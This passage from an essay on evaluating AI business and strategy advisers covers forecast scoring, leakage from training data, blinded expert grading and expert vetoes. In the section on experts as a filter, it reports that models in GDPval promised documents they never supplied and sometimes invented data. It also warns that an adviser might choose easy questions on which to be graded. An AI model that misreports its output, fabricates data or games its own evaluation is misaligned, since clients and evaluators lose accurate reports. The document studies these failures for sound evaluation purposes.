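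To test how much the experts' changes of mind reflect the quality of the advice, evaluators can sometimes have the model argue for the option it rejected, without telling the experts. If experts switch to the rejected options nearly as often as to the real advice, their changes of mind are weak evidence that the advice is good. Evaluators should also limit the length of the arguments, check the facts in them and record the experts' own choices beforehand. They should include cases in which the model and the experts already agreed, with the model arguing for the other option. Otherwise a second look can only raise the agreement rate, as happened at Manipal.

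### Forecasts attached to the advice

An AI adviser can attach predictions to its advice that can later be checked against outcomes. When it recommends a new market, for example, it might add that a company entering that market has a 70% chance of reaching a sales target within a year. Evaluators can grade this forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the company reaches the target, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. An adviser does best on average by stating its actual estimate of the probability.

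One decision can produce many forecasts, which partly eases the shortage of cases. The gain is limited because forecasts about the same market tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.3, ten forecasts are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones. At ten forecasts per decision, the equivalent of 360 independent results would take about 130 decisions, rather than the 36 needed if the forecasts were independent.

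Forecasts don't remove the problem of the untaken option either. An adviser might give a company a 60% chance of success in India and 30% in Indonesia. If the company enters only India, the Indonesia forecast can't be scored, although the advice depended on comparing the two. Advice can also change the outcome being forecast, so the adviser should say what it expects if the client takes a particular step. Otherwise, a warning that leads a government to prevent a crisis could wrongly count as a bad forecast.

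The choice of score matters too. In the Kickstarter tournament, the pooled managers ranked the projects much less accurately than the best investor, but their top five captured 85% of the available money, while the investor's top five captured only 50%. The managers' mistakes were mostly about mediocre projects, whereas the investor missed some of the big winners. A fund that depends on a few successes would have done better with the managers. Evaluators should therefore choose questions that affect what the client stands to gain or lose, and not leave the choice to the adviser, who could pick easy ones.

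### Past decisions with the results withheld

Historical cases let evaluators compare advice with known outcomes without waiting. An evaluator can describe a merger from 2015, hide what happened next and ask the AI what it would have advised. A human expert who remembers the merger can say so, but a language model may have been trained on text about it and use that information without any sign of it. Csaszar and colleagues call this training-data leakage, and they avoided it by choosing projects that started after the models' training had ended.

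Allen and McDonald masked the names in their simulation so that it would be new to a model. Masking is harder for famous cases, because a model may recognize the company from the facts alone. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which grades models on business-school cases against solutions written by instructors, found no word-for-word copies of its cases in common public training collections. Its researchers can't rule out that AI companies trained their models on the cases privately. The solutions are also expert opinions, and an instructor who knew how a case turned out may well have written the outcome into the solution.

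Evaluators can easily test for memorization by asking the model to name the company behind each masked case and by comparing its accuracy on events from before and after its training ended. A sharp drop on later events suggests that the model had memorized the earlier outcomes. Using only recent events is safer, but evaluators must again wait for the outcomes. Kickstarter projects finish within weeks, whereas a market entry can take years to show results, by which time the model is obsolete.

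### Grading the reasoning

Experts can also grade the reasoning behind the advice, whether or not they agree with the conclusion, so that the AI doesn't lose marks just for disagreeing with them. Graders who don't know who wrote the advice can check whether the facts are right, whether the plan allows for a rival's response, and whether it lists what would change the recommendation.

But good-looking reasoning is a surrogate measure, and research on managers shows how it can fail. Csaszar and colleagues describe an earlier study in which MBA students who considered more distinct factors predicted Kickstarter results better, so a grader might reward breadth. The Academy of Management's Technology and Innovation Management division summarizes an experiment in which managers weighed strategic options under time pressure. Those with an AI considered more factors, but their foresight did not improve.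 Breadth was correlated with good judgment among unaided students, much as extra heartbeats were with sudden death in heart patients, but increasing it artificially did not have the expected effect.

### Experts as a filter

The case for expert rating is strongest when it is used to reject bad advice rather than to rank good advice. Experts can detect many failures without knowing how events will turn out. In GDPval, experts most often rejected a model's work because it had not followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised a document and didn't supply it, and all the models sometimes invented data. In the wargame, an experienced officer could see that firing on the militia vessels conflicted with the order to avoid escalation. A panel can find such faults within days, before anyone acts on the advice.

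To filter out bad strategic advice, graders should be asked to name a specific fault that another expert can check, such as a false figure or a broken law, rather than whether they agree with the advice. They then can't reject advice just because they would have done something else. Two or three experts from rival schools are more useful for this than ten from one school, because a fault that rival schools all recognize is unlikely to be a matter of doctrine.

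Adding human judgment at the end can make a better forecast worse, which Csaszar and colleagues call an augmentation trap. When they combined the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the correlation with the money raised fell from 0.74 to 0.67. That combination averaged two opinions, but experts can filter advice without averaging. If the experts can only veto advice for a fault they can demonstrate, unusual recommendations get through, and the client can attach forecasts to them and try them first on a small scale.
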